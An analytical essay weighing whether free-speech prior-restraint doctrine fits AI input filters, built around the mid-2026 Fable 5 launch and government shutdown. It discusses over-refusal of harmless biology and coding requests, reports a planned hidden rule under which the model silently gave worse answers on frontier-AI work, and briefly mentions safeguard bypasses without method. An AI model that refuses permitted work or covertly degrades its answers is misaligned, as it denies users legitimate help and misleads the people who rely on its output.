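# Prior Restraint and AI Input Filters: What Free Speech Law Suggests About Blocking Requests in Advance

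## What prior restraint means and how an AI input filter works

An AI input filter is an automated classifier that checks a request to an AI model and can block it before the model answers. Developers of the most capable models use these filters to keep people from getting help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but the filters also block people with harmless requests. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that when its writer typed "What is protein?" into Claude Fable 5 the day after Anthropic released it, the system sent the question to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 was answering the same question normally.

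Judges and pamphleteers have argued since the seventeenth century about when an authority may block speech in advance instead of waiting to see its effects. American courts in particular have developed extensive reasoning against doing so. That reasoning might help people who design or judge AI input filters decide whether to block requests in advance at all, and if so, for which harms, under what rule, at what level of suspicion, and with what notice and review. But it might not apply, because a chatbot filter differs from a royal censor in several important ways.

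### Prior restraint and subsequent punishment

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing system that stops speech before it happens, such as a requirement that a censor approve a pamphlet before it is printed. Subsequent punishment is a penalty or an award of damages that comes after the speech, when its content and effects can be seen, as when a jury finds the pamphlet libellous and makes its author pay. Either can ruin the author, but subsequent punishment comes after people have had a chance to read the pamphlet, while under a prior restraint they may never learn that it existed.

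The distinction comes from English press licensing. Under the Licensing of the Press Act 1662, nobody could lawfully print a book without a licenser's approval. The licenser depended on the book's subject. Senior judges approved law books, and the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London approved works of divinity and philosophy. John Milton had attacked an earlier licensing order in *Areopagitica* (1644), arguing in part that anyone learned enough to judge books well would find the job too tedious to accept, since it meant reading them all. Parliament let the Act lapse for good in 1695.

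In the 1760s, the jurist William Blackstone wrote that the liberty of the press in English law consisted in "laying no previous restraints upon publications". Anyone could publish, but anyone who published something "improper, mischievous or illegal" had to answer for it. A government could therefore respect this freedom fully and still jail its critics after they had spoken. The US Supreme Court read the American guarantee of free speech in much the same way as late as 1907, in *Patterson v. Colorado*. Later courts added a good deal of protection against punishment, but prior restraints are still the hardest restrictions for the government to justify.

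*Near v. Minnesota* (1931) gave the rule its modern force. In 1927 Jay Near and Howard Guilford began publishing *The Saturday Press* in Minneapolis, an antisemitic paper that accused the police chief and other officials of letting gangsters run the city. At least one of its stories led to the conviction of a racketeer. Floyd Olson, the county attorney and one of the paper's targets, sued under a 1925 state law that let a court shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory newspaper" as a public nuisance. A judge ordered the publishers to stop after a hearing that neither of them knew about, and later made the order permanent, covering any publication of that description under any name. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the law, classing scandalous newspapers as nuisances alongside brothels and noxious weeds.

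The US Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes focused on how the law worked in practice rather than the form of the lawsuit. Officials could bring a publisher before a judge, and unless the publisher proved that the charges were true and that he had printed them with good motives, the court would suppress the paper and treat further publication as contempt. Hughes wrote that this "is of the essence of censorship". The result did not depend on whether Near's accusations were true. Hughes allowed that exceptional cases, such as news of troop movements in wartime, might justify a restraint. Later decisions developed this into a test under which courts apply a "heavy presumption" that any prior restraint is invalid, which the government has to overcome.

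Justice Pierce Butler, dissenting, thought the majority had misused the term "prior restraint". No licenser had read *The Saturday Press* before it went to print. A court had acted on the evidence of nine published issues, which Butler saw as a remedy for wrongs already done. The majority cared more that the order covered issues not yet written. As a result, American law uses one term for two rather different things, a licenser who reads each text in advance and a judge who forbids future texts after reading past ones. An AI input filter is far more like the licenser. It checks every request, including those from people with no record of wrongdoing, before there is any effect to judge. Closing the account of a user who had misused a company's model would be closer to the order against Near, and Butler's objection would be stronger there.

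Other legal systems treat prior restraint differently. The European Court of Human Rights allows prior restraints but subjects them to "the most careful scrutiny", a standard it set in *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991). British courts had barred two newspapers from reporting the memoirs of a former intelligence officer. The European Court accepted the ban for the months before the book came out in the United States but found a violation for the period after, when little secrecy remained. The American Convention on Human Rights, a 1969 treaty that most Latin American states have joined but the United States has not ratified, is stricter. Its Article 13 bans prior censorship and allows only liability after the fact, with a narrow exception that lets states control access to public entertainments for the moral protection of children. In 2001 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights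 held on this basis that Chile had broken the treaty by banning the film *The Last Temptation of Christ* outright.

European lawyers have also gone furthest in applying the idea to software. Vargas Penagos's *The digital prior restraint* treats upload filters, which social media platforms use to screen posts before anyone else can see them, as a type of prior restraint, whether platforms adopt them voluntarily or under legal pressure. In 2022, in a case that Poland brought against the copyright directive, the EU's Court of Justice asked for "a particularly tight legal framework" around such filters. Yet the European Court of Human Rights wrote in *Sanchez v. France* (2023) that some moderation or automatic filtering of comments would be desirable, to catch clearly unlawful ones quickly. In Europe, then, calling a filter a prior restraint leads courts to ask what safeguards it has, whereas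 in an American court the label would nearly settle the case. The analogy to AI input filters is imperfect, because they screen what a person asks a machine rather than what a person wants to tell others.

### From request to answer

The process starts with a request, which in a plain chat is the user's message and the conversation before it. When the model can use tools, the request may also include files, search results and the output of other programs. On Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, any of this material can trigger the cybersecurity checks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

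A classifier, an AI system usually much smaller than the model it guards, then scores the request. Its developers write down which topics and tasks are in scope, assemble example requests on both sides of that line, and train the classifier on them until it can sort new requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this sequence for its biology filter. Staff rewrote a "constitution" of rules with detailed exceptions for benign uses, built new training data from it, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still flagged harmful content. Such a classifier typically produces a number, say between 0 and 1, that measures how closely the request resembles the in-scope examples. The number should not be read as the chance that the person asking means harm, because the text alone reveals very little about the person.

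Next the system compares the score *s* with a threshold *t* and blocks the request if *s* ≥ *t*. Suppose "What is protein?" scores 0.15, a question about how vaccine makers grow a live virus scores 0.55, and a request for help making a pathogen spread more easily scores 0.97. A threshold of 0.9 blocks only the pathogen request, 0.5 also blocks the vaccine question, and 0.1 blocks all three. A filter could therefore block the protein question even though the classifier correctly ranked it as the most harmless of the three. If instead the written rules covered nearly all of biology, the protein question would get a high score, and any reasonable threshold would block it. The user sees the same block either way, but the first fault calls for a higher threshold and the second for narrower rules.

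The model answers a request that scores below the threshold. If the request scores above it, the system can refuse or use a fallback, which means passing the request to a less capable and less dangerous model. The user may have some say in this. According to Anthropic's help pages, if people turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation, and they can then edit the message and try again or send it to a weaker model themselves. Some systems check a flagged request again before acting. On Opus 5, a probe that takes little compute reads the model's internal activations on every request, and only the requests it flags go to a second model for a fuller judgment. Classifiers can also read the answer as the model writes it, which is a different kind of control.

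Whatever the design, each request ends in one of four ways.

| | The filter blocks it | The filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Correct block | Missed harm (false negative) |
| **Legitimate request** | Wrongful block (false positive) | Correct pass |

Two error rates follow from the table. The wrongful-block rate is the share of legitimate requests that the filter blocks, and the missed-harm rate is the share of harmful requests that it lets through. If a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, a filter with a wrongful-block rate of 2% and a missed-harm rate of 10% catches 90 harmful requests and misses 10. It also blocks 1,998 legitimate ones. Because harmful requests are so rare, fewer than one in twenty blocked requests is harmful, even with a wrongful-block rate of only 2%.

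The table depends on what "legitimate" means, and Anthropic's account of its biology filter uses "false positive" in two senses that treat legitimate requests differently. It defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content that is out of scope, so blocking a virologist's honest question is not an error if the developer has put virology in scope. But it also says that Fable 5 deliberately launched with "almost all biology queries blocked", and that the company expected many false positives as a result. This second sense includes legitimate requests stopped by a rule working as written. It is the better one for weighing the burden on users, so "wrongful block" here means a legitimate request that the filter stops, whether because the classifier misread the rule or because the rule was too broad. The law has a similar distinction between an official who misapplies a statute and a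 statute that forbids too much.

### A filter beside the model, or a model that declines

A developer can also train the model itself to turn down dangerous requests. In that case no separate classifier screens the request, and the model writes a refusal or partial answer as it would any other response. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists such training as one of several layers of defence, alongside classifiers and a retrospective search for patterns of misuse. Users have trouble telling the layers apart. Anthropic notes that people experience an over-cautious classifier as a model that refuses reasonable requests, and the common term "over-refusal" covers both.

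A developer can change a separate filter without changing the model. After researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity protections in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier to target that technique and had it ready by the end of the month. A developer can also run the same model with the filter for the public and without it for a few trusted users. Critics of a separate filter can point to a written rule, a threshold that somebody chose and the moment at which the system acted. A licensing system has similar parts, so the legal comparison fits filters better than trained refusals, where the limits emerge from training and a given refusal is hard to trace to a specific rule.

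### The Fable 5 launch

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the protections lifted. Fable 5 came with separate classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, meaning large-scale attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead, and the system notified the user. The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) reproduces the pop-up shown to one user who had asked about mitochondria, which warned that the safety measures "may flag safe, normal content as well". Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the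 filters cautiously to release the model sooner, and that for the time being it was sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It reported that under 5% of sessions involved any fallback to Opus 4.8, a figure that includes both correct and wrongful blocks.

At launch, Fable 5 also had a fourth restriction, which Anthropic had planned to hide from users. If a request seemed aimed at building frontier language models, Fable 5 would give a worse answer without saying so. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers called this "secret sabotage". Within two days, Anthropic had replaced it with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was offline from 12 June until 1 July because of US export controls, and it returned with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic said would flag more harmless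 coding and debugging work. On 7 August, the company narrowed the biology filter and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

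## Whether a rule against government censors bears on a company's filter

The First Amendment forbids Congress from making laws that abridge the freedom of speech, and the courts have extended the ban to the states and to all public officials. Anthropic is a private company, so a biologist whose question Fable 5 routed to a weaker model in June 2026 could complain, cancel the subscription or try a competitor, but had no constitutional claim.

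People who call an AI input filter a prior restraint may be making a legal claim or an analogy. The doctrine does not ordinarily bind a company's filter as law, although a government order can change that. The analogy is that courts' reasons for distrusting censors are also reasons to distrust the filter. Some scholars give grounds for rejecting the analogy outright, because they think a machine's answer is not protected speech.

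### Why the law stops at governments

The First Amendment restricts only the government, a limit lawyers call the state action requirement. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a private nonprofit that ran public-access cable channels in New York had suspended two producers whose film criticised it. The producers sued under the First Amendment and lost by five votes to four. The Supreme Court held that hosting other people's speech is not traditionally a job for governments alone, so doing it does not make a private body part of the government. A federal appeals court used the same reasoning in 2020 when it rejected a suit against YouTube, despite YouTube's enormous audience. Answering questions has never been a job for governments alone either, so an AI developer is at least as safe from such suits.

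The company may also have its own First Amendment rights. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority compared a platform that leaves posts out of its feed to a newspaper editor, and said that a state may not override such choices to get a mix of views it prefers. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed but asked whether this would still hold if a platform's owners let an AI tool decide which posts were "hateful" and remove them.

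That doubt applies less to Anthropic's filters, since its staff wrote the rules used to train the classifiers. But a chatbot that declines a virology question is not assembling anything, as a platform does when it arranges posts into its own feed, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether such a refusal is expression. If a refusal is expression, a law ordering Anthropic to answer the question would itself face a First Amendment challenge.

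### The argument from analogy

Emma Llansó, then at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, argued against upload filters in a 2020 article, *No amount of "AI" in content moderation will solve filtering's prior-restraint problem*. Such a filter inspects every post, including the great majority that nobody would ever have complained about, and makes publication depend on passing. Defenders of upload filters usually promise that the software will become more accurate, but Llansó thought this missed the objection, because a more accurate filter would still screen every post before publication.

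Only part of this carries over to AI input filters. A model has to read a request to answer it, so the inspection adds less than it does on a platform that would otherwise just carry the post. The need for permission carries over completely. Fable 5 answers any user's request only if a classifier lets it through.

The law professor Enrique Armijo argues in the *William & Mary Bill of Rights Journal* that a platform's moderation is its own protected speech, even when an algorithm does the moderating. Users therefore have no First Amendment claim against the platform, and the government may not rewrite its rules. Yet he also argues that automated filtering before publication works much like a prior restraint. Users get no notice beforehand and no reasons that a lay person could follow, and the software inevitably blocks more than it should, a defect that would normally be enough to strike down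 a statute. Armijo wants platforms to offer many of the notice and procedural rights that the First Amendment demands of governments. In his view no legislature could require this, so companies would have to do it voluntarily.

Some of the reasons for the rule against government censors depend on the state's power to police and imprison. Courts fear that officials will suppress their critics, and a filter aimed at toxins and malware gives Anthropic little chance to do that. Other reasons apply to companies too. People whose job is to stop dangerous material are blamed for what they miss but rarely for what they stop by mistake, and the public cannot judge material it never sees. Both are true of Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. A successful bypass became international news within days, but no newspaper will report that one programmer's debugging question was wrongly sent to Opus 4.8. The analogy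 therefore gives a developer good reason to count wrongful blocks and let users contest them. It gives much weaker support to a presumption that the filter should not exist, because that presumption comes from fear of the state.

### Objections to the analogy

A prior restraint stops a speaker from reaching an audience. Someone who asks Fable 5 how a toxin binds to a receptor is not addressing an audience, and blocking the question doesn't keep anything already written from the public. The user can still look in a textbook, ask a rival model or write about the subject unaided. Similarly, nobody calls it censorship when a chemistry professor declines to explain nerve agents to a stranger.

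SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, an essay from a project that measures which topics AI models refuse, replies that earlier filters acted on finished posts, while AI filters act as people write, so some text is never written. The press licensers also left people free to talk, yet lawyers came to call their work censorship. As more writing passes through AI systems, a model that won't help with a topic makes that topic harder to write about. SpeechMap calls this a tax on speech. It concedes that people can still write without help, but expects that option to matter less every year.

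The comparison with the press is weaker than SpeechMap suggests, because the licensers had authority over every lawful press in England and Anthropic controls only its own models. The burden on a blocked user depends on the next best tool. For somebody asking about mitochondria it was close to nothing, since Opus 4.8 could answer well. It would have been much greater for a virologist who needed an ability that only Fable 5 had. The burden would also grow if every leading developer blocked the same topics, whether by agreement or under pressure from one government, because users could no longer switch to a model with a different filter.

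The law professor Peter Salib raises a more basic objection in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that an AI system's answers are not protected speech because they are not the speech of anyone with constitutional rights. The AI system itself has no such rights. The developer has built something that can say almost anything and has no particular message to convey, much as parents do not speak through their children. The user asks a question, which is different from saying the answer. Salib accepts that the First Amendment still covers activities around speech, such as listening and preparing to speak, but with weaker protection.

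TechFreedom, a technology policy group in Washington, bases its argument instead on the reader's right to receive information. The Supreme Court protected that right in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law had told the post office to hold mail from abroad that officials judged to be communist propaganda unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court struck the law down because it burdened the addressee, and did not need to decide whether the foreign sender had any rights. By the same reasoning, it might not matter that nobody with rights wrote the chatbot's answer.

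The two positions differ less than they seem to, since Salib also leaves the listener some protection. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida took a position between them in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive it. But that right applies against governments and does not oblige an unwilling company to supply the information, just as the addressee in *Lamont* could not have forced a foreign publisher to mail a pamphlet.

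### When officials lean on a company

Governments often get speech blocked by pressuring the companies that carry it. Bloch-Wehba (2020), in *Automation in Moderation*, describes laws in Germany, Australia and the European Union that demand fast removal of unlawful posts and leave platforms to work out how. She argues that platforms unsure exactly what the law requires tend to block too much, and the government can deny having chosen any particular block.

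In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), an early American case on this question, Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission could not ban anything, but it sent a distributor lists of objectionable titles, thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what he had done, and he returned the books to their publishers. The Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that he had acted voluntarily and called the arrangement a system of prior administrative restraints. The publishers won even though a private business had taken their books off sale. The decision is also the source of the "heavy presumption" against prior restraints. A user blocked by a filter that officials had demanded would be in the publishers' position.

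The Court returned to the subject in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to go easy on the insurer Lloyd's over unrelated breaches if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may try to persuade a company or criticise it harshly, but they may not use their power over it to punish or suppress views they dislike. To tell persuasion from coercion, the Court considered how the official put the request, whether she had authority over the company, whether the company took the request as a threat and whether she mentioned consequences.

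*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), decided a few weeks later, made such cases hard to bring. Two states and five social media users said that federal officials had pushed platforms into suppressing posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court held, six to three, that they had no standing to sue. They had to connect pressure from a particular official to a particular platform's action against their own posts. This was hard to show because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had sometimes begun before the officials contacted them. An order against the officials might also have had no effect, since the platforms would have been free to keep their rules.

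### The export-control directive of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for voluntary review before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, after government testers in the United States and Britain helped probe its safeguards.

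On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, the company said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It complied, but argued that any power to block a release should rest on a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

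*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the government and Anthropic disagreed about what had happened. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, a trusted partner had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon operable, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic described a narrow trick that exposed a few minor flaws, which weaker public models could also find. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear, and wanted Congress to set standards for any such power.

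The legal authority for the ban looked weaker after Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce had used an "is informed" notice, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and in confidence. The department relied on a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the ban to nationals of every country. The essay also doubts that using a model over the internet is an export, because the user never receives its weights, the numbers that make it work.

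*Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Legion, a Californian company whose Canadian developers had lost access to the models, sued in Washington on 23 June. The company argued, among other things, that the models and their outputs were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some controls. This argument is statutory but close to a free speech claim.

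While the models were offline, Anthropic worked with the government on the new cybersecurity classifier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with the stricter filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Legion then dropped its suit, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's lawyers, and no court ever ruled on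 the directive.

SpeechMap calls the result the first government-negotiated speech boundary in a frontier model. The documents support much of this. The government shut the model down, tested its filters and approved its return, but neither side has published what the government asked for. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, so instead of the test results, the public has only Anthropic's summary that the testers found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

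SpeechMap says that Anthropic and the government negotiated the thresholds and that Anthropic can no longer loosen them, which is more than the documents show. Anthropic says it trained the classifier in close cooperation with the government. In the same post, it promises to keep refining the classifier to flag fewer harmless requests, and it doesn't mention needing permission. A company might write this whether or not it needed permission, so SpeechMap's reading is a reasonable suspicion that outsiders cannot confirm.

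The biology filter is the better test. SpeechMap argues that outsiders cannot tell whether officials made no demands about biology, made demands that the filter already met, or would have made demands if the filter had been weaker. Anthropic narrowed the filter in August, which suggests that it kept some freedom there, though officials may have agreed to the change in private.

SpeechMap is too pessimistic about the cybersecurity filter when it says that the *Murthy* plaintiffs had far more evidence than anyone would have here. A programmer whose harmless debugging request the new classifier blocks can point to a dated order from an agency with direct power over Anthropic, a shutdown that followed within hours, and the company's own account of building the filter with officials to deal with the bypass that prompted the order. No plaintiff in *Murthy* had a chain of evidence like that. A remedy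 would be harder to get, because the government has lifted the order, and a court that condemned it could not make Anthropic loosen a filter that the company says it wants. *Vullo* is also an awkward fit, since Commerce appears to have worried about hacking and not about anybody's opinions.

Anthropic went to court in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk to national security. In August a federal judge in California held that the designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Neither ruling concerns Fable 5's filters, but they show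 who is able to sue. Anthropic had its own speech and contracts to defend, while a user who gets a slightly worse answer has little to sue over.

### Licensing the release of models

The government's involvement continued after Fable 5. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. It said this should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). In August the administration reportedly completed its framework for reviewing frontier models and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls that framework voluntary in name only. If a developer needs approval to release a model, and approval depends on how strict its filters are, the filters become partly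 the government's, and prior restraint doctrine begins to matter even though it does not bind companies.

Before such a system existed, Mark and Scher (2025) argued in *Governing AI R&D* that a requirement to get approval before releasing a model, whether for download or as an online service, would be an "administrative prior restraint". They thought courts would probably allow it, because the approval process could include the procedural protections that the Supreme Court requires of licensing schemes. They argued that an order classifying AI research would instead be a "classic" prior restraint, and that to defend it the government would have to prove that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

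Their confidence depends on good procedure, which the same export regulations lacked in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials told him that it was a munition and that he needed a licence. The Commerce Department later took over the rules, which treated posting encryption code online as an export if foreigners could reach it, even from inside the United States.

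The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) held by two votes to one that requiring a licence to export encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard the majority considered hardly a limit at all. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they referred an application to the President, and an applicant who lost could not go to court.

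Two of the majority's points bear on the dispute over Fable 5. SpeechMap worries that the law does not address cases where officials restrict speech without aiming at it. All three judges in *Bernstein*, including the dissenter, agreed that the purpose of the regulations was irrelevant to whether they were a prior restraint. The majority also rejected the argument that a licensing rule is harmless because people can express themselves some other way. The judges observed that Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without equations, but that this would not justify licensing economists who use them. Telling people to write the text themselves is therefore a much better answer to a complaint about a company's filter than to one about a government's.

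The precedent is weak. The court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The majority had also stressed that its holding was narrow. It covered source code, which programmers read and discuss, and expressed no opinion on object code, the version that a machine runs. Mark and Scher wrongly report that the court denied that object code is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that national security interests can outweigh that protection. In February 2026, the Third Circuit ruled in a case about files for 3D-printed guns that the First Amendment does not protect purely functional code with no expressive purpose.

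Judge Thomas Nelson's dissent in *Bernstein* anticipated that ruling. He thought encryption code was mainly a tool for building a machine that keeps messages secret, even if a few academics might also use it to express ideas, and that Bernstein should have had to show how the rules affected his own work. Under Nelson's reasoning, a request for a working chain of exploits would be a request for a tool. A researcher's request to find and explain the weakness in a published program is closer to what Bernstein was doing. Anthropic designed Fable 5's cybersecurity filter to block both kinds of request.

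## Choosing between blocking a request and acting after the answer

Officials who worried about Bernstein's encryption program could have let him publish it and prosecuted anyone who later used it to commit a crime. American courts generally prefer this approach. In 1971 the board of a city-run theatre in Chattanooga, Tennessee, refused a promoter's request to stage the musical *Hair*. Its members had not seen the show or read the script, but they had heard about nudity and obscenity in productions elsewhere. In *Southeastern Promotions v. Conrad* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled for the promoter because the refusal was a prior restraint imposed without adequate procedures. The majority wrote that a free society would rather "punish the few who abuse rights of speech after they break the law" than silence them and everyone else in advance.

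An AI developer can similarly block a request, or let the model answer and act later against people who misuse the answers. Most large developers do some of both. How far they should rely on blocking depends partly on whether the lawyers' reasons for waiting until after someone has spoken still hold when a classifier replaces a human censor.

### The reasons for waiting, applied to a filter

Thomas Emerson's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955) gives the best-known list of reasons to distrust prior restraint, starting with the amount of speech that officials inspect. A licenser reads everything, including the plainly innocent, whereas a prosecutor usually looks only at cases that somebody has complained about. An input filter also inspects everything, but so does a company that acts later. Nobody else sees a private chat to complain about it, so the company can find misuse only by scanning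 the conversations itself. Heldt's *Upload-Filters* contrasts upload filters with the older practice of notice and takedown, in which a platform removes a post after someone reports it. That practice depends on users seeing each other's posts, so a chatbot company has no equivalent. Emerson's first reason is therefore a good argument against scanning private conversations, but it gives a developer little reason to prefer banning users afterward to blocking their requests.

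Emerson also worried about delay. A censor who holds up a film's release ties up its investors' money. An AI filter takes a fraction of a second, and under Fable 5's fallback a blocked user still got an immediate answer from a weaker model. Delay hardly matters here, except to users who need something only the stronger model can do.

His point about effort applies even more to a filter than to a licenser. A prosecutor has to commit staff, money and time, and so thinks harder before starting, while a licenser can suppress a text with "a simple stroke of the pen". Once a developer has set a threshold, blocking one more request takes almost no money or effort, and the user bears nearly all the harm of a mistake. But if the developer bans a customer, it loses the fees and may have to deal with a complaint, so it has some reason to have a person look at the conversation first.

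In the Minnesota Law Review (1981), the law professor Vincent Blasi stressed that whoever imposes a prior restraint has to judge the speech in the abstract. A licenser, or a judge asked for an injunction, has to guess at things a jury in a later trial can learn, such as what the speaker said, who heard it and what happened next. The Chattanooga board had even less to go on, since it judged a show by its reputation. An input filter is in some ways closer to that board than to the seventeenth-century press licensers, who had the whole manuscript, because the filter sees only the question, before there is any answer to judge. This reason applies fully to input filters, and it is also the one that engineers can do most about, by checking the answer as well. Acting later doesn't solve the problem completely, because a company that reviews a conversation a week afterwards knows what the model wrote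 but usually doesn't know what the user did with it.

Emerson thought the most significant feature of censorship was its effect on the people who run it. "The function of the censor is to censor," he wrote, and censors build their careers on finding things to suppress. Personal whims make this worse. Mayton (1982), in *Toward a Theory of First Amendment Process*, mentions a Memphis film censor who banned scenes of train robberies, apparently because he had once been robbed on a train. A classifier has no career or grudges, and it gives the same text the same score no matter who sends it. The staff who write its rules do have careers to protect, but their company loses customers when it blocks too much, which was not true of any royal licenser. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter within two months of launch. The pull towards caution is therefore weaker in a company than in a censor's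 office, unless officials can punish the company for what it misses. That is roughly what happened in June 2026 with Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, which Anthropic tightened.

The last relevant reason is publicity. Prosecutors have to make their case in open court, while a licenser's decisions seldom come to light, so the public cannot examine or criticise them. With a filter, publicity depends on what the company tells the user. A journalist could write about Fable 5's reaction to "What is protein?" because the system showed that it had switched models. Nobody could have written a similar story about the hidden limits on AI research that Anthropic first planned. Account bans are no more open than filters, since a company bans people in private, without a jury and with whatever evidence it likes. Much of what Emerson valued in later punishment came from the courts, which are not involved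 when a company acts after the answer.

A filter is harsher than a licensing law in one respect. As Mayton points out, licensing laws rely on the threat of punishment, so a determined speaker can defy them. Fred Shuttlesworth, a Baptist minister, marched in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963 without the permit the city required, and in 1969 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the permit law was unconstitutional. A user blocked by a filter can't do the same, because they never get an answer from that model to publish and so have no conviction to challenge in court.

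Emerson conceded that licensing offers certainty. Some publishers preferred it because they could find out what officials would forbid without risking prosecution. He thought this was bad for society because it encouraged timidity and reduced speech. For a scientist using a chatbot, though, that certainty is an advantage, because a scientist whose question is blocked by a filter loses one answer but can still use the account.

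### Critics of the preference for later punishment

The law professor John Jeffries, in *Rethinking Prior Restraint* (1983), doubted that the category is useful. He accepted that licensing is dangerous, but thought courts could object directly that it covers too much speech and gives officials too much power. Injunctions have different problems, and he saw no good reason to assume that they are worse than criminal laws against the same speech. Scordato (1989) went further and argued that the usual justifications for treating prior restraints differently lack logical coherence. A filter designer can accept much of this, because whether a filter counts as a prior restraint matters less than how many legitimate requests it stops, who notices, and what users can do about it.

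Mayton argued that the law has the ranking backwards, and that punishing speech afterward is worse than restraining it in advance. In 1799, a committee of Congress defended the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government, on the ground that it restrained nobody in advance. James Madison called that distinction a mockery. Mayton's later examples include the First World War, when the government brought some 2,000 prosecutions over speech, one of which sent the socialist leader Eugene Debs to prison for an anti-war speech. Around 1980, a district attorney in Atlanta kept prosecuting the distributors of magazines and films that his office considered obscene. The distributors could eventually no longer afford to defend themselves, so they agreed to stop selling the material if he dropped some forty pending cases, and no court had to find all of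 it obscene.

The threat a speaker faces is roughly the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it, plus the cost of fighting the case even if the speaker wins. Laws about speech are usually vague, so careful people also avoid some speech that is lawful. That speech never comes before a judge, so nobody corrects the mistake. An injunction names particular people and particular speech, and a judge grants it after hearing both sides. Mayton thought this made it the least harmful way of suppressing speech, as well as an effective one. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, an ambiguous espionage law did not deter the *New York Times*, but the paper said it would obey a court order.

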